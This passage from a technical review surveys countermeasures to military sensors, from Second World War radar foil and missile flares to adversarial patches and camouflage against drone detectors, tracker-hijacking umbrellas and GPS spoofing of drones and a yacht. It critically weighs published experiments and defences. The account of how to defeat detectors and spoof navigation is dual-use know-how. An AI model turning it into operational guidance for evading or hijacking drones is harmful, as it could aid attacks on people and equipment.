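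Because of this secrecy, combat reports can omit countermeasures that already exist. Those from 1942 contain no sign that foil could blind radar, although specialists in both countries knew it could. For the same reason, if nobody has seen a countermeasure used against a drone's detector, that is weak evidence that none exists.

### A year of repair and counter-repair

On the night of 24 July 1943, a force of 746 British bombers dropped 92 million radar-reflecting strips on the way to Hamburg. The strips produced echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft, and German ground radars could no longer reliably direct searchlights, guns or fighters. O'Dell gives the British losses as 1.5% of the force, compared with 7.2% in a raid on the same city a year earlier in similar weather. In the next three raids on Hamburg, all within ten days, losses rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%.

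| Date | Event | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 1943 | German engineers demonstrate a device to separate aircraft from foil | 17 days |
| 17 August 1943 | German night-fighters use new tactics in strength | 24 days |
| Early 1944 | Most night-fighters carry a new radar that the foil does not affect | About 6 months |
| 13 July 1944 | A night-fighter with the new radar lands in England by mistake | Almost a year |
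| Days later | British bombers drop strips that affect the new radar | About a year |

The fastest effective response to foil was a change in tactics that needed no new radar. Ground controllers had been guiding each fighter to a single bomber, which foil made nearly impossible. But a cloud of foil also showed roughly where the whole stream of bombers was going, so controllers began broadcasting a running commentary on the stream's position, and pilots flew into the stream and searched for themselves. The RAF lost 7% of its bombers the first time fighters did this in strength.

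The device that engineers demonstrated on 10 August relied on the Doppler effect, the change in a radio echo's frequency when the reflecting object moves. Foil drifts with the wind while a bomber flies at hundreds of miles an hour, so their echoes differ in frequency. The January 1943 report had already proposed this method, which helps explain why the demonstration came only seventeen days after the British first used foil. But the remedy had not reached every radar, and on most nights foil still hampered those that aimed anti-aircraft guns. On 24 March 1944 strong winds scattered the foil, and O'Dell attributes 50 of the 72 bombers lost that night to guns aimed by radar. The wind also scattered the bombers, which made them easier to pick off, so the loss of foil cover may not fully explain the toll. Still, the losses suggest that foil had been protecting bombers from the gun radars eight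 months after its first use.

The new fighter radar, SN-2, avoided the problem by using a frequency that the existing strips did not suit. British losses over Germany reached 6.3% in January 1944, and on 30 March the RAF lost 95 of 795 bombers sent to Nuremberg. SN-2 was only part of the reason, because German stations and fighters were also tracking signals from the bombers' own navigation and warning radars. O'Dell's figures are hard to reconcile with Churchill's claim that losses never returned to their pre-Window level. O'Dell puts the average for August to December 1942 at 4.5%, although this figure and the one for January 1944 may not cover comparable raids.

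SN-2 was in wide use for about six months before the British could examine one and learn which frequency to attack. They already had strips that worked against it, a longer type they had made to deceive coastal radars during the Normandy landings.

### Missiles, flares and the wrong test examples

An early heat-seeking missile had an infrared detector in its nose and, roughly speaking, steered towards the strongest heat source it could sense, which was normally a jet engine. The American Sidewinder, one of the first, was used in combat in 1958, according to *Freedom's Flying Snake*. A flare could draw such a missile away from the aircraft if it gave off more heat than the engine in the infrared band the detector could sense.

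American testers confirmed this with a captured weapon. The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974), a declassified US Air Force report, describes flights between December 1970 and February 1971. A fighter carried the guidance units of two missiles, the American Falcon and the Soviet Atoll, one or five miles behind a B-52 bomber. Once the units were tracking the bomber, its crew released one to three flares and turned away. The units followed the flares in every valid test except one, in which a single flare burned poorly. The testers warned that the bomber's engines were running fairly cool, so the flares outshone them by a wide margin. Nobody launched a missile, so the tests did not show whether one would have missed the bomber.

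Engineers responded by making the guidance check more than brightness. A flare lights up suddenly, slows and falls away from the aircraft, and may give off a different mix of infrared wavelengths from an engine. Public sources on which missile used which check are poor. Two discussions among flight-simulator players, *The AIM-9 Sidewinder* and *AIM-9X Performance*, mention all these kinds of check but are not reliable evidence about any particular model.

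John Manclark described the best-known failure of such checks. He commanded a secret American squadron of Soviet-built MiG fighters around 1986, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG*. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) reproduces his recollection from an article by the journalist Bill Sweetman. He said that in 1987 the AIM-9P version of the Sidewinder missile ignored American flares and went straight for the target, but followed Soviet flares. By his account, the Soviet flares were dirty, no two looked the same, and they differed from American ones in burn time, brightness and the way they separated from the aircraft. He said the designers had built the missile to reject American flares.

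The story is plausible, but it comes from one man's memory 25 years later, with no figures for how many flares the squadron tried or how often they worked. *The AIM-9 Sidewinder* gives a similar account of a different version, the AIM-9M. Its checks supposedly failed because Soviet flares brightened too slowly to trigger them. The details may have changed in the retelling, or several missiles may have had the same weakness. Manclark said the same thing had happened with equipment still in service.

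If he is right, the missile passed its early tests because they used the same flares its designers had worked from. The missile had no training data, but the Soviet flares were equivalent to an out-of-distribution input. Developers can make the same mistake with a detector by testing it only against their own army's camouflage. Manclark's squadron found the fault because it had real Soviet flares, fired from a dispenser recovered from an aircraft shot down in Afghanistan. These sources do not date the repair closely enough to establish an adaptation time. They show only that flares still worked in early 1971 and that the United States had a missile that resisted some of them by 1987.

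### Written rules and learned ones

The Allies could measure a captured torpedo's microphones, trace its circuits and work out most of what made it turn. A captured learned detector would be harder to understand, but not necessarily harder to attack. With white-box access to the model, a program can try thousands of patterns before the first outdoor test, whereas the Americans had to run real torpedoes at real ships.

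The old sensing rules also depended on physical properties that the target could hardly avoid having. A fast ship makes noise, a jet engine is hot and a metal aircraft reflects radio waves. To defeat these rules, the opponent usually had to add something louder, hotter or more reflective. A coat of paint may be enough to defeat a learned detector that relies on a faint texture.

Learned software should be quicker to repair. Germany had to build a new radar and fit it to its night-fighters, whereas a drone maker can send out new parameters as a file. But retraining helps only if the sensor records the difference that the software needs. It cannot make a seeker compare two infrared bands if its detector measures only one, or help a camera that cannot distinguish painted wood from steel at 500 metres.

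The recovery after Hamburg also depended on people changing their methods while the equipment was still vulnerable. Controllers gave pilots a different kind of information, and the pilots relied on their own eyesight. The crew of a drone with no radio link can make such changes only between launches, by choosing another route or kind of target, and only if someone has told them why the last attack failed.

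## Experiments on target recognition

If Manclark's account is right, the Sidewinder followed Soviet flares because its designers had worked only from American flares. Scharre tells a similar story about a learned system in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). In a programme called Squad X, engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days with Marines who walked around in front of a robot's cameras so that its detector could learn to recognise people. The engineers then parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected.

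All eight Marines evaded the detector. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another walked disguised in the branches of a fir tree. None of them needed to know how the software worked. The detector had been trained on six days of people walking, which presumably included nothing like this, so the Marines were giving it out-of-distribution inputs.

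The trial shows that soldiers can defeat a detector in this way, but it gives little idea of how often. The story includes no control test in which Marines walked up to the detector on the same day without the tricks, so we don't know how many it would have caught. If it normally caught nine in ten, the tricks worked extremely well, but if it caught only one in ten, all eight Marines would have escaped notice 43% of the time without them. The two Marines in one box also count as one attempt, and people are more likely to retell a trial with eight successes than one with three.

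### Patches pasted into photographs

Most published experiments test adversarial patches, which are patterns small enough to print and stick on an object. Researchers usually begin by digitally pasting a patch into existing photographs, because this costs almost nothing and they can repeat it thousands of times.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, a freely available 2018 detector that they had retrained to find cars in overhead photographs. They had white-box access and compared three patch placements: on the car's roof, around three sides of the car, and along two sides.

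YOLOv3 gives each candidate an objectness score, which rates whether there is any object there at all. If a car's score is *s* without the patch and *s′* with it, the patch has reduced objectness by

(*s* − *s′*) / *s*.

Woo and Lee averaged the reduction in score over the cars in their test pictures. The largest average reduction was 85.51%, enough to take a score of 0.9 down to 0.13. They also measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the cars and falls when it reports cars that are not there. Without a patch, the detector's average precision was 56%. As a control, they put random patterns in the same places as the patches.

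| Placement | Objectness reduction, computed pattern | Objectness reduction, random pattern | Average precision, computed pattern | Average precision, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 29% | 6% | 20% |
| Around three sides | 86% | 21% | 7% | 27% |
| Along two sides | 67% | 16% | 11% | 40% |

The best placement depends on the measure. Surrounding the car lowered objectness the most, but the roof patch lowered average precision slightly more. Much of the attack's effect comes from covering part of the car, whatever the pattern. On the roof, a random pattern produced 40% of the computed pattern's reduction in objectness, but 72% of its loss in average precision.

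Woo and Lee also added artificial rain, snow, fog, autumn colours and changes of brightness to the test pictures. The patch around the car kept most of its effect, reducing objectness by 78%. Without any patch, the artificial weather cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 34%, so fog would help an army hide from such a detector more than it would weaken these patches.

### Printing them out

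The outdoor evidence on this type of attack comes from an earlier experiment. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) also attacked a YOLOv3 car detector, then printed their patches and put them on or around three cars. They filmed a side street from 40 metres up in a building, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Woo and Lee also print a table of outdoor results. Its caption cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven values and the numbers of video frames match theirs, so the two papers contain only one outdoor experiment between them.

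Outdoors, nobody can film exactly the same frame with and without a patch, so Du and colleagues divided a car's average objectness score in the frames with a patch by its average in the frames without one. A ratio of 0.25 means the average score was a quarter as high with the patch.

On the side street, roof patches gave ratios between 0.20 and 0.34 across two cars, in sun and shade, parked and moving. Patches around the car gave 0.43 and 0.75, so they were weaker outdoors even though they had reduced objectness most on the computer. Woo and Lee argue that a patch on the ground works by altering the car's surroundings, so small errors in position or viewpoint can spoil its effect, while a roof patch moves with the car. This is plausible, but the reversal was observed with only two cars on one street.

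In the car park, the ratios for the three cars were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75. A ratio of 0.75 would lower a score of 0.9 only to about 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would still report the car.

Du and colleagues report testing random patterns only on the computer, where a random roof pattern cut objectness by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. Outdoors, the computed patches cut it by 66–80% in the side street, which is good evidence that the pattern itself mattered there. In the car park, two of the three cars lost no more than 51%, so a sheet of random colours might have done as well. The comparison is rough because the digital and outdoor measures are averaged differently.

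The conditions also favoured the attack. Du and colleagues had white-box access to the detector, and computed their patches on hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights as the later videos. An army could photograph its own fixed depot as often as it liked, but would find it much harder to learn which detector an incoming drone carries and at what height it will arrive.

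### A failure in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reached almost the opposite conclusion. The team, mostly at the American research organisation RAND, computed patches against four versions of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN. They then had a drone film a Jeep driving in the California desert, with printed patches on its roof or on the ground along its route. In 22 videos, mostly shot from 400 feet (about 120 metres), they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

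The same patches had worked on the computer. Against the version of the detector trained on drone photographs, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size had no effect. But average recall, which reflects the share of real vehicles the detector finds, only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch had mostly filled the picture with false detections, which might draw a drone to the wrong spot as a decoy would, but it left the real vehicle detectable.

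To check for a simple mistake, Hartnett and colleagues photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, and the detector did report false objects in them. They also pasted a patch digitally into the desert pictures, where it worked. They suspect that the printed patches failed in the drone's pictures because of scale. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size cancelled the attack completely.

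The mismatch in the desert was far larger. In the satellite photographs used for one of the detectors, the smaller patch had covered the equivalent of a 48-metre square, but the printed version measured 1.2 metres. An opponent who knew the right scale would have made it larger, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a correctly scaled patch would work.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that computed patches pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with current models and methods. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a patch computed at one scale fails at another. They acknowledge that they judged some results by eye and did not vary the conditions systematically. They also point out that low-tech ways of hiding vehicles and making decoys already exist, so the patches in any experiment are of practical interest only if they work better.

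### Subtracting the effect of an ordinary sticker

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, ran the most careful controls of these experiments. They pasted computed decals onto vehicle roofs in a simulated city, seen from 19 to 63 metres up. They tested four detectors, six segmentation models (learned systems that label every pixel of a picture) and another segmentation model that searches for whatever a user describes in words. They tried three descriptions with this last model, which brought the total to thirteen test conditions.

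For each condition they counted the vehicles that the model found in the clean picture and lost when the decal was there. They then did the same with an ordinary decal of equal size, which had a similar cargo-marking design but no computed attack. The net effect is

share lost with the computed decal − share lost with the ordinary decal.

The detector FCOS stopped detecting 5.3% of vehicles when they carried one computed decal and 4.9% when they carried the ordinary one, a net effect of 0.4 percentage points. The highest net effect on any detector was 2.6 percentage points. Without the ordinary decal as a control, a reader would have credited the attack with the full success rates of 3–7%.

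The net effect varied far more among segmentation models: it was 0.596 on one and 0.017 on another. The first had found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean pictures, so it was already a poor model. Shrestha and colleagues had computed the decals with white-box access to two other models, yet the decals affected this one much more than either of those. An army therefore cannot assume that its software is safe just because the opponent designed an attack on different software.

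An ordinary cargo marking, which had not been optimized to fool the model that takes descriptions in words, made it miss about a third of the vehicles. A countermeasure can also make a vehicle easier to find. A plain grey square on the roof of a box truck made one of the segmentation models outline the truck better in 96% of pictures, because the model had been missing much of the featureless box.

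One segmentation model missed more vehicles when the camera was lower or pointed closer to straight down. In views from almost directly above, it missed 69% of vehicles from below 30 metres, 18% from between 30 and 40 metres, and 4% from above 50 metres. Across all heights, it missed 29% of vehicles when the camera pointed within 10 degrees of straight down, and none when it pointed more than 60 degrees away from straight down.

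Some of the most impressive pictures in this field probably come from an easier task, in which a separate pattern is computed for each picture. Shrestha and colleagues did this for 24 pictures, and every pattern succeeded. A single printable decal that had to work on all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same pictures. Soldiers would need the single decal, because they cannot change a printed one for every frame of a drone's video.

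They also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each model with and without it. A small model close to the camera fills as much of the picture as a real vehicle farther away, so they could reproduce the simulated heights on a table or driveway. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 usable pairs, both with and without the decal.

Twenty-one failures do not prove that the decal never works. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when

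*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

With 95% confidence, the test rules out only success rates above 13.3%. The rate in the matching simulation was 12.1%, so the printed decals may have been as effective as the simulated ones and done worse in the test by chance.

The limit is probably too tight as well, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. If each position counts as one attempt, seven failures exclude only success rates above about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a firm answer would require on the order of a hundred pairs, and they warn against applying their figure to full-size vehicles outdoors.

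### Why the results disagree

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed test on | Three real cars | One real Jeep | Two die-cast models |
| Height of camera | 40–60 m | Mostly about 120 m | Equivalent of about 20–49 m |
| Pattern computed on | Pictures of the same places | Other aerial and satellite pictures | Simulated city |
| Purpose of pattern | Lower the score for the car | Cause as many errors as possible | Make the model miss the vehicle |
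| Outcome | Average score fell by 25–80% | No effect in any frame | No success in 21 pairs |

Scale probably explains most of the disagreement between Du and Hartnett. Du and colleagues matched the patch to the place and height of the filming, while Hartnett and colleagues got the scale wrong by a factor of about 40 in at least one case. Shrestha and colleagues' simulation supports this explanation, since the patch's effectiveness fell steeply with height. White-box access explains less of the disagreement, because all three teams had it for at least one detector.

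It is harder to explain why Shrestha and colleagues found so little effect on detectors even in simulation, at heights where Du's patches worked. They required one decal to work on many vehicles and to look like an ordinary marking. Such realism weakens the attack. In a test with smaller decals on one segmentation model, the full set of restrictions cut the success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%. They also used different detectors and subtracted the results of a control. Any of these could account for the difference, and nobody has tested Du's patches and theirs on the same cars.

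The evidence that attacks generally weaken between digital tests and real-world use is thinner than Shrestha and colleagues' citations suggest. They cite experiments by Hartnett and by Woo and Lee as two independent signs of this weakening, but Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from Du and show substantial effects. There is much better evidence that a patch can lose its whole effect when its scale is wrong.

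A target appears larger in a drone's camera as the drone approaches. At a distance of 1 km, the lock-on range that CSIS reports, each pixel of the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated would cover about 1.4 metres. A two-metre decal would fill a pixel or two and blur into a patch of average colour. A drone that locks on from that distance must have a narrower view or a finer camera, but distance still removes fine detail first. Coarser disguises, such as stripes across a whole truck, depend less on fine detail. By the time the drone is close enough to resolve a computed pattern, it may have switched to a tracker, which follows the target from frame to frame and has to be fooled separately.

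### Camouflage clothing and transfer

Patches tend to be gaudy, so a person looking at the picture will notice them. Two papers from 2026 test patterns that look more like ordinary military camouflage, in both cases on people.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, has the better control because it compares computed patterns with random arrangements of the same colours, both on the clothes of computer-generated people. A recent detector's average precision was 0.59 to 0.70 with the random patterns, depending on the colours, and 0.26 to 0.29 with the computed ones. When the researchers pasted patches of the pattern over people in ordinary photographs, the drop in average precision was only 0.02 to 0.06.

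The patterns also fooled related detectors. Across several versions of the YOLO family, average precision fell by a mean of 0.37, with losses from 0.18 to 0.51 for individual models. But when the researchers kept the shapes and swapped the colours, most of the effect disappeared. Cloth fades, gets muddy and changes colour with the light, so this sensitivity to colour could be a serious obstacle outdoors, and the paper includes no physical test.

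*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested patterned clothing on eight detectors, again on a computer. When they computed the pattern against Faster R-CNN, that detector missed 93% of the people, and the other seven missed between 40% and 96%. When they computed it against the newer YOLOv8, that detector missed 67%, and the others between 14% and 79%. They compared the results with earlier attack patterns, not with plain clothes, so some of those misses may not be due to the pattern.

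In the earlier arithmetic about varied software, *c* stood for the correlation between the failures of different detectors. These figures make it unlikely that *c* is near zero for detectors that share a design or training data, but they don't give its value, because that would require knowing which pictures defeated both detectors of a pair. Protection also depends on which detector an army adds. In Yan and colleagues' second test, adding the detector with the 14% miss rate would have given far more protection than adding the one with the 79% miss rate.

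### What a certified defence guarantees

Adversarial training is an obvious defence. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a system still labels correctly after an attacker has made the most damaging change they can find within a fixed limit. On the tiny photographs in ten categories that Crawford and colleagues also used, accuracy without an attack is close to 100%. In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74%, three points above the previous best, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The attacker could change each colour value by up to eight steps out of 255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

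Robust accuracy depends on which attacks the testers try, so a better attack can lower it. A certified defence has a mathematical proof covering every possible change to the input within a set limit, including untested ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version of this defence in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method takes a picture, adds random noise to every colour value and has the network label the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise, and the label with the most votes wins. Suppose there are two possible labels and "truck" wins a share *p* of the votes. Then no change to the picture smaller than

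*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of votes into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. To measure the size of a change, one squares the difference in every colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

The proof works because changing the picture shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the distributions of copies before and after the change mostly overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. A large majority therefore remains a majority even if the other votes change.

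With *σ* = 0.5 and 84% of the votes, *R* is about 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Cohen and his colleagues could certify correct answers at that radius for 49% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, so if the network mistakes a tank for a barn, the method can certify that wrong answer.

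An allowance of 0.5 is tiny by the standards of a paint shop. Changing all three colour values of a single pixel by 0.3 gives √(3 × 0.3²) = 0.52, which already exceeds it. A vehicle that fills 100 by 50 pixels has 15,000 colour values, and if new paint changes each of them by 0.3, the total is

0.3 × √15,000 ≈ 37,

more than 70 times the allowance. To stay within it, the new paint could differ from the old by only about one brightness step out of 255, which nobody would notice.

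More noise raises the limit but obscures the image. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies produced the same label, the method could certify a radius of only about 3.8 times *σ*. To cover the repainted vehicle, *σ* would have to be almost 10, or ten times the difference between black and white, and that much noise would hide the vehicle. The certificate therefore gives no information about whether a new coat of paint would defeat the detector.

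Other guarantees suit patches better because they limit the patch's area but let the attacker choose any colours inside it. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), covers parts of the picture in turn so that at least one cover hides the whole patch, then checks whether the answers agree. On ImageNet, it gave certified correct answers for 62% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The defender has to fix the maximum patch size in advance, though, and any patch on a truck's roof will grow past 2% of the frame as a drone dives at the truck. If the patch takes up most of the roof, a cover large enough to hide it will also hide most of the truck.

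## Experiments on tracking and navigation

When a drone steering by camera misreads an image, it flies off course and takes its next image from the wrong place, so the error affects what it sees next. Engineers call this a closed loop. All the patch experiments described so far, even the outdoor ones, were open-loop, because the detector's output did not steer anything and so could not affect the next image.

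A drone that tracks its target in a closed loop can correct its aim with every frame, so a constant tracking error does not grow with distance. If the tracker places the middle of a truck a tenth of the truck's length too far forward, the drone hits that far from the middle whether it started its dive 300 metres away or 800. A drone that navigates without any outside reference cannot make these corrections. With a constant compass error of 2 degrees, it is 35 metres off course after 1 km and 350 metres off after 10 km.

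### An umbrella that draws drones closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) made drones fly towards an attacker by causing a tracking error. They tested drones that follow a person at a set distance. The tracker draws a box around the person in each frame. People look smaller from farther away, so the drone flies forward when the box shrinks and backs off when it grows. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker then draws its box around a small part of the pattern, and the drone approaches until the box is back to its old size.

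If the false box is *r* times as wide as the true one, a drone that started at distance *d* stops at *r* × *d*. A box half as wide as the true one brings it from 12 metres to 6. If *r* keeps falling as the drone gets closer, the drone keeps approaching.

Xie and colleagues flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the software inside. They chose 9 metres as one threshold for success because a net gun reaches that far, and 6 metres as another because a known attack on drone cameras works at that distance. They counted any distance under half a metre as a crash.

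| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 80% |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and ten flights without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 26%. The results for these drones also include no flights with a plain umbrella. But Xie and colleagues recorded the DJI controller's screen, which showed the box shrinking onto the pattern, and they observed that the open-source trackers mostly kept working when a person held a plain umbrella.

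The researchers printed several umbrellas, each with a pattern computed against a different open-source tracker, but only one worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looks roughly like a standing figure to a human viewer, so the drones may have followed it as a picture of a smaller person. That would make it closer to a decoy than to a pattern that exploits one network's parameters.

Their tests on recorded video support this reading. Each pattern's score is the average of its success rates under strict and lenient definitions of success. Patterns designed to keep pulling the drone closer scored 53.6% against the tracker they were computed on, compared with 36.0% for a printed photograph of the person. Against other trackers, they averaged only 4.0%, while patterns without that design, including the human-like one, averaged 13.1%.

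The paper also reports success rates of 100% with white-box access, but in those tests an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the bounding box regained its original size. The runs started between 6 and 12 metres away, so some were within the 9-metre limit from the start. Two umbrellas brought the drone within half a metre every time, which is a more informative result. Even so, the tests could not show whether a flying drone would overshoot, brake late or lose its target in a turn.

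Xie and colleagues tested three published defences against the attack. One checks whether the box's recent movements resemble a pedestrian's. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of ordinary attacks but only 2.8% of attacks redesigned to evade it. Another compares the tracker with a separate detector and checks the person's pose. It raised an alarm for 52.4% of the redesigned attacks and 66.3% of plain umbrellas, so an operator could not have used it to distinguish an attack from a plain umbrella.

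The umbrella would do little to protect a truck from an attack drone, which is supposed to close in anyway. It is more useful against surveillance drones that stay out of reach. Its range is also short. Xie and colleagues designed it for tracking within 20 metres, though tests with a high-resolution phone camera suggested that it might work at 30 or 40 metres.

### False satellite signals

Satellite spoofing exploits a similar loop. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, broadcasts encrypted signals for military users and open ones for everyone else. The format of the open signals is public, so anyone can imitate them. After Iran captured a CIA drone in December 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had spoofed the drone's GPS. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) call this claim highly questionable because the drone should have been using the encrypted signals,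 but the claim prompted them to ask how hard it would be to spoof a civilian drone.

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team tested spoofing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter that cost about $80,000 according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*. It hovered 18 metres above the ground, about 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals made the receiver report that the helicopter was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control.

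The Hornet measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. But its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height, so false GPS signals were able to force it down. Shepard and colleagues controlled the drone only briefly. They found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer one precisely, because the spoofer's operator has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment.

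A year later the laboratory spoofed a 65-metre yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, about 30 miles off Italy on its way from Monaco to Rhodes, according to UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways. Its captain kept correcting for the drift, and each correction took the yacht farther off course.

In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys began the attack with a false drift of 0.5 metres per second, then raised it to 2 metres per second once the yacht was 200 metres off course. They later ran the yacht's records through their own detector, which compared the GPS position every 250 seconds with a position predicted from heading and speed. The yacht's speed sensor was broken, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. The detector missed the slow drift, but in four of five test timings it caught the faster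 one before the yacht was 700 metres off course.

The slow drift went undetected because it looked like an ocean current. At 0.5 metres per second, the yacht was 200 metres off course in under seven minutes, so the detector had time for only one or two checks. More frequent checks would not have helped, because false movement is harder to distinguish from ordinary disturbance over a shorter interval. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that with a safety margin of only 200 metres, their detector would miss a well-planned attack about 90% of the time. In another calculation, a ship with a 7 km margin was at almost no risk.

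Psiaki and Humphreys reported in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that off-the-shelf receivers had no defences against spoofing at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *How to Detect a GPS Spoof on a Superyacht* later showed a live demonstration of a detector that senses the direction of incoming signals. Direction can reveal a single spoofer because all its signals come from one place, whereas signals from real satellites come from across the sky.

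*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists other defences, including checking signal strength and comparing against inertial sensors or a camera. It describes digital signatures, which let a receiver verify that a message came from a satellite, as a feature of future systems, although Europe's Galileo satellites already broadcast them. Small drones have gained the least from these defences because they typically lack the extra sensors for a good cross-check, and a careful spoofer can get past the simple signal tests they have.

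### How a drone finds its position by camera

Visual navigation with a stored map usually involves four steps.

A network first converts the camera picture into a list of numbers called a descriptor. It is trained to give similar descriptors to pictures of the same place, even if the light or angle differs.

The software then compares this descriptor with those of stored pictures and picks the closest. To save memory, some systems split each descriptor into pieces and replace each piece with the nearest value from a short list. Li and Shang (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* that an attacker can target the boundaries between these values, since a small change in the picture can switch a piece to a different value.

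The stored picture's coordinates give a rough position. To refine it, the software finds points that appear in both the camera picture and the map, then calculates where the camera must have been. Many systems assume flat ground. Those that allow for hills and buildings need elevation data, which is often much coarser than the map and sometimes out of date, according to *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026).

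Finally, the drone combines this position with a prediction from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The prediction is smooth and fast, but its error grows until an outside position corrects it. The usual way to combine the two is a weighted average. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the camera position one of 5 metres, the weight on the camera is

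10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

If the camera puts the drone 10 metres east of the prediction, the combined estimate moves 8 metres east.

Such corrections have worked in real flights. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, a 2025 paper, describes the winning system in a drone competition, which compares the height of the terrain below with a stored height map. On one flight, the team deliberately gave the drone a starting position that was wrong by 32 metres, and it had corrected the error by the end. On another, the position error fell to about 4 metres once some trees came into view. During the competition, the compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in places, but flights longer than 1 km ended because the battery ran down, not because the drone was lost.

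### Snow, look-alike places and altered pictures

Published accuracy figures can leave out the worst failures. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts a position as correct if it is within 25 metres and as drift if it is more than 50 metres off, but calculates the mean error only over the parts of the flight without drift. A drone that drifted for half its flight could therefore still have a low mean error.

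Seasonal changes cause some of these failures. *VISTA* (2025) compared drone flights over the same route at different times of year. The established methods it tested performed much worse as the seasonal gap between flights widened, and they discarded the stretches over water, which offered no features to match.

*One year in a forest* (2026) tested how seasonal change affects map-based navigation, using a ground vehicle in a subarctic forest. The researchers tested five methods with a map made in summer, autumn or winter, on separate drives in each of those seasons. The vehicle always drove in the same direction along forest roads. The best method, which uses laser scans, mostly kept its error below 2% but exceeded that in two winter tests. These figures may not apply to drones, because sensors on a ground vehicle detect trunks and snowbanks that a drone's downward-facing sensors do not.

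Snow can cover a whole route overnight, so every drone with the same summer map could have trouble on the same day. That would be a common-mode failure that no opponent had to cause. It may be easier to fix than a flaw in a detector, because new images of the ground can help even without retraining the network.

Repetitive terrain seems to affect accuracy less than one might expect. *GOOSELoc* (2026) matched pictures from a ground vehicle to aerial photographs of off-road country and counted how many other places in each photograph looked similar. Every method tended to have larger errors where there were more look-alikes, but the rank correlations were only 0.04 to 0.23, and even the highest would account for only about 5% of the variation in error rankings. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) tested drone pictures from four cities and also found that similar-looking areas hurt accuracy, as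 did sparse texture and seasonal changes.

Deliberately altering images can do far more damage, at least in tests on a computer. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) matched 3,876 pictures taken from a car driving through Oxford under cloud to pictures of the same route in sunshine. They then altered the cloudy pictures to fool one network, MixVPR, and tried the same altered pictures on three others.

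| Network | Mean error, original pictures | Mean error, altered pictures | Median error, original pictures | Median error, altered pictures |
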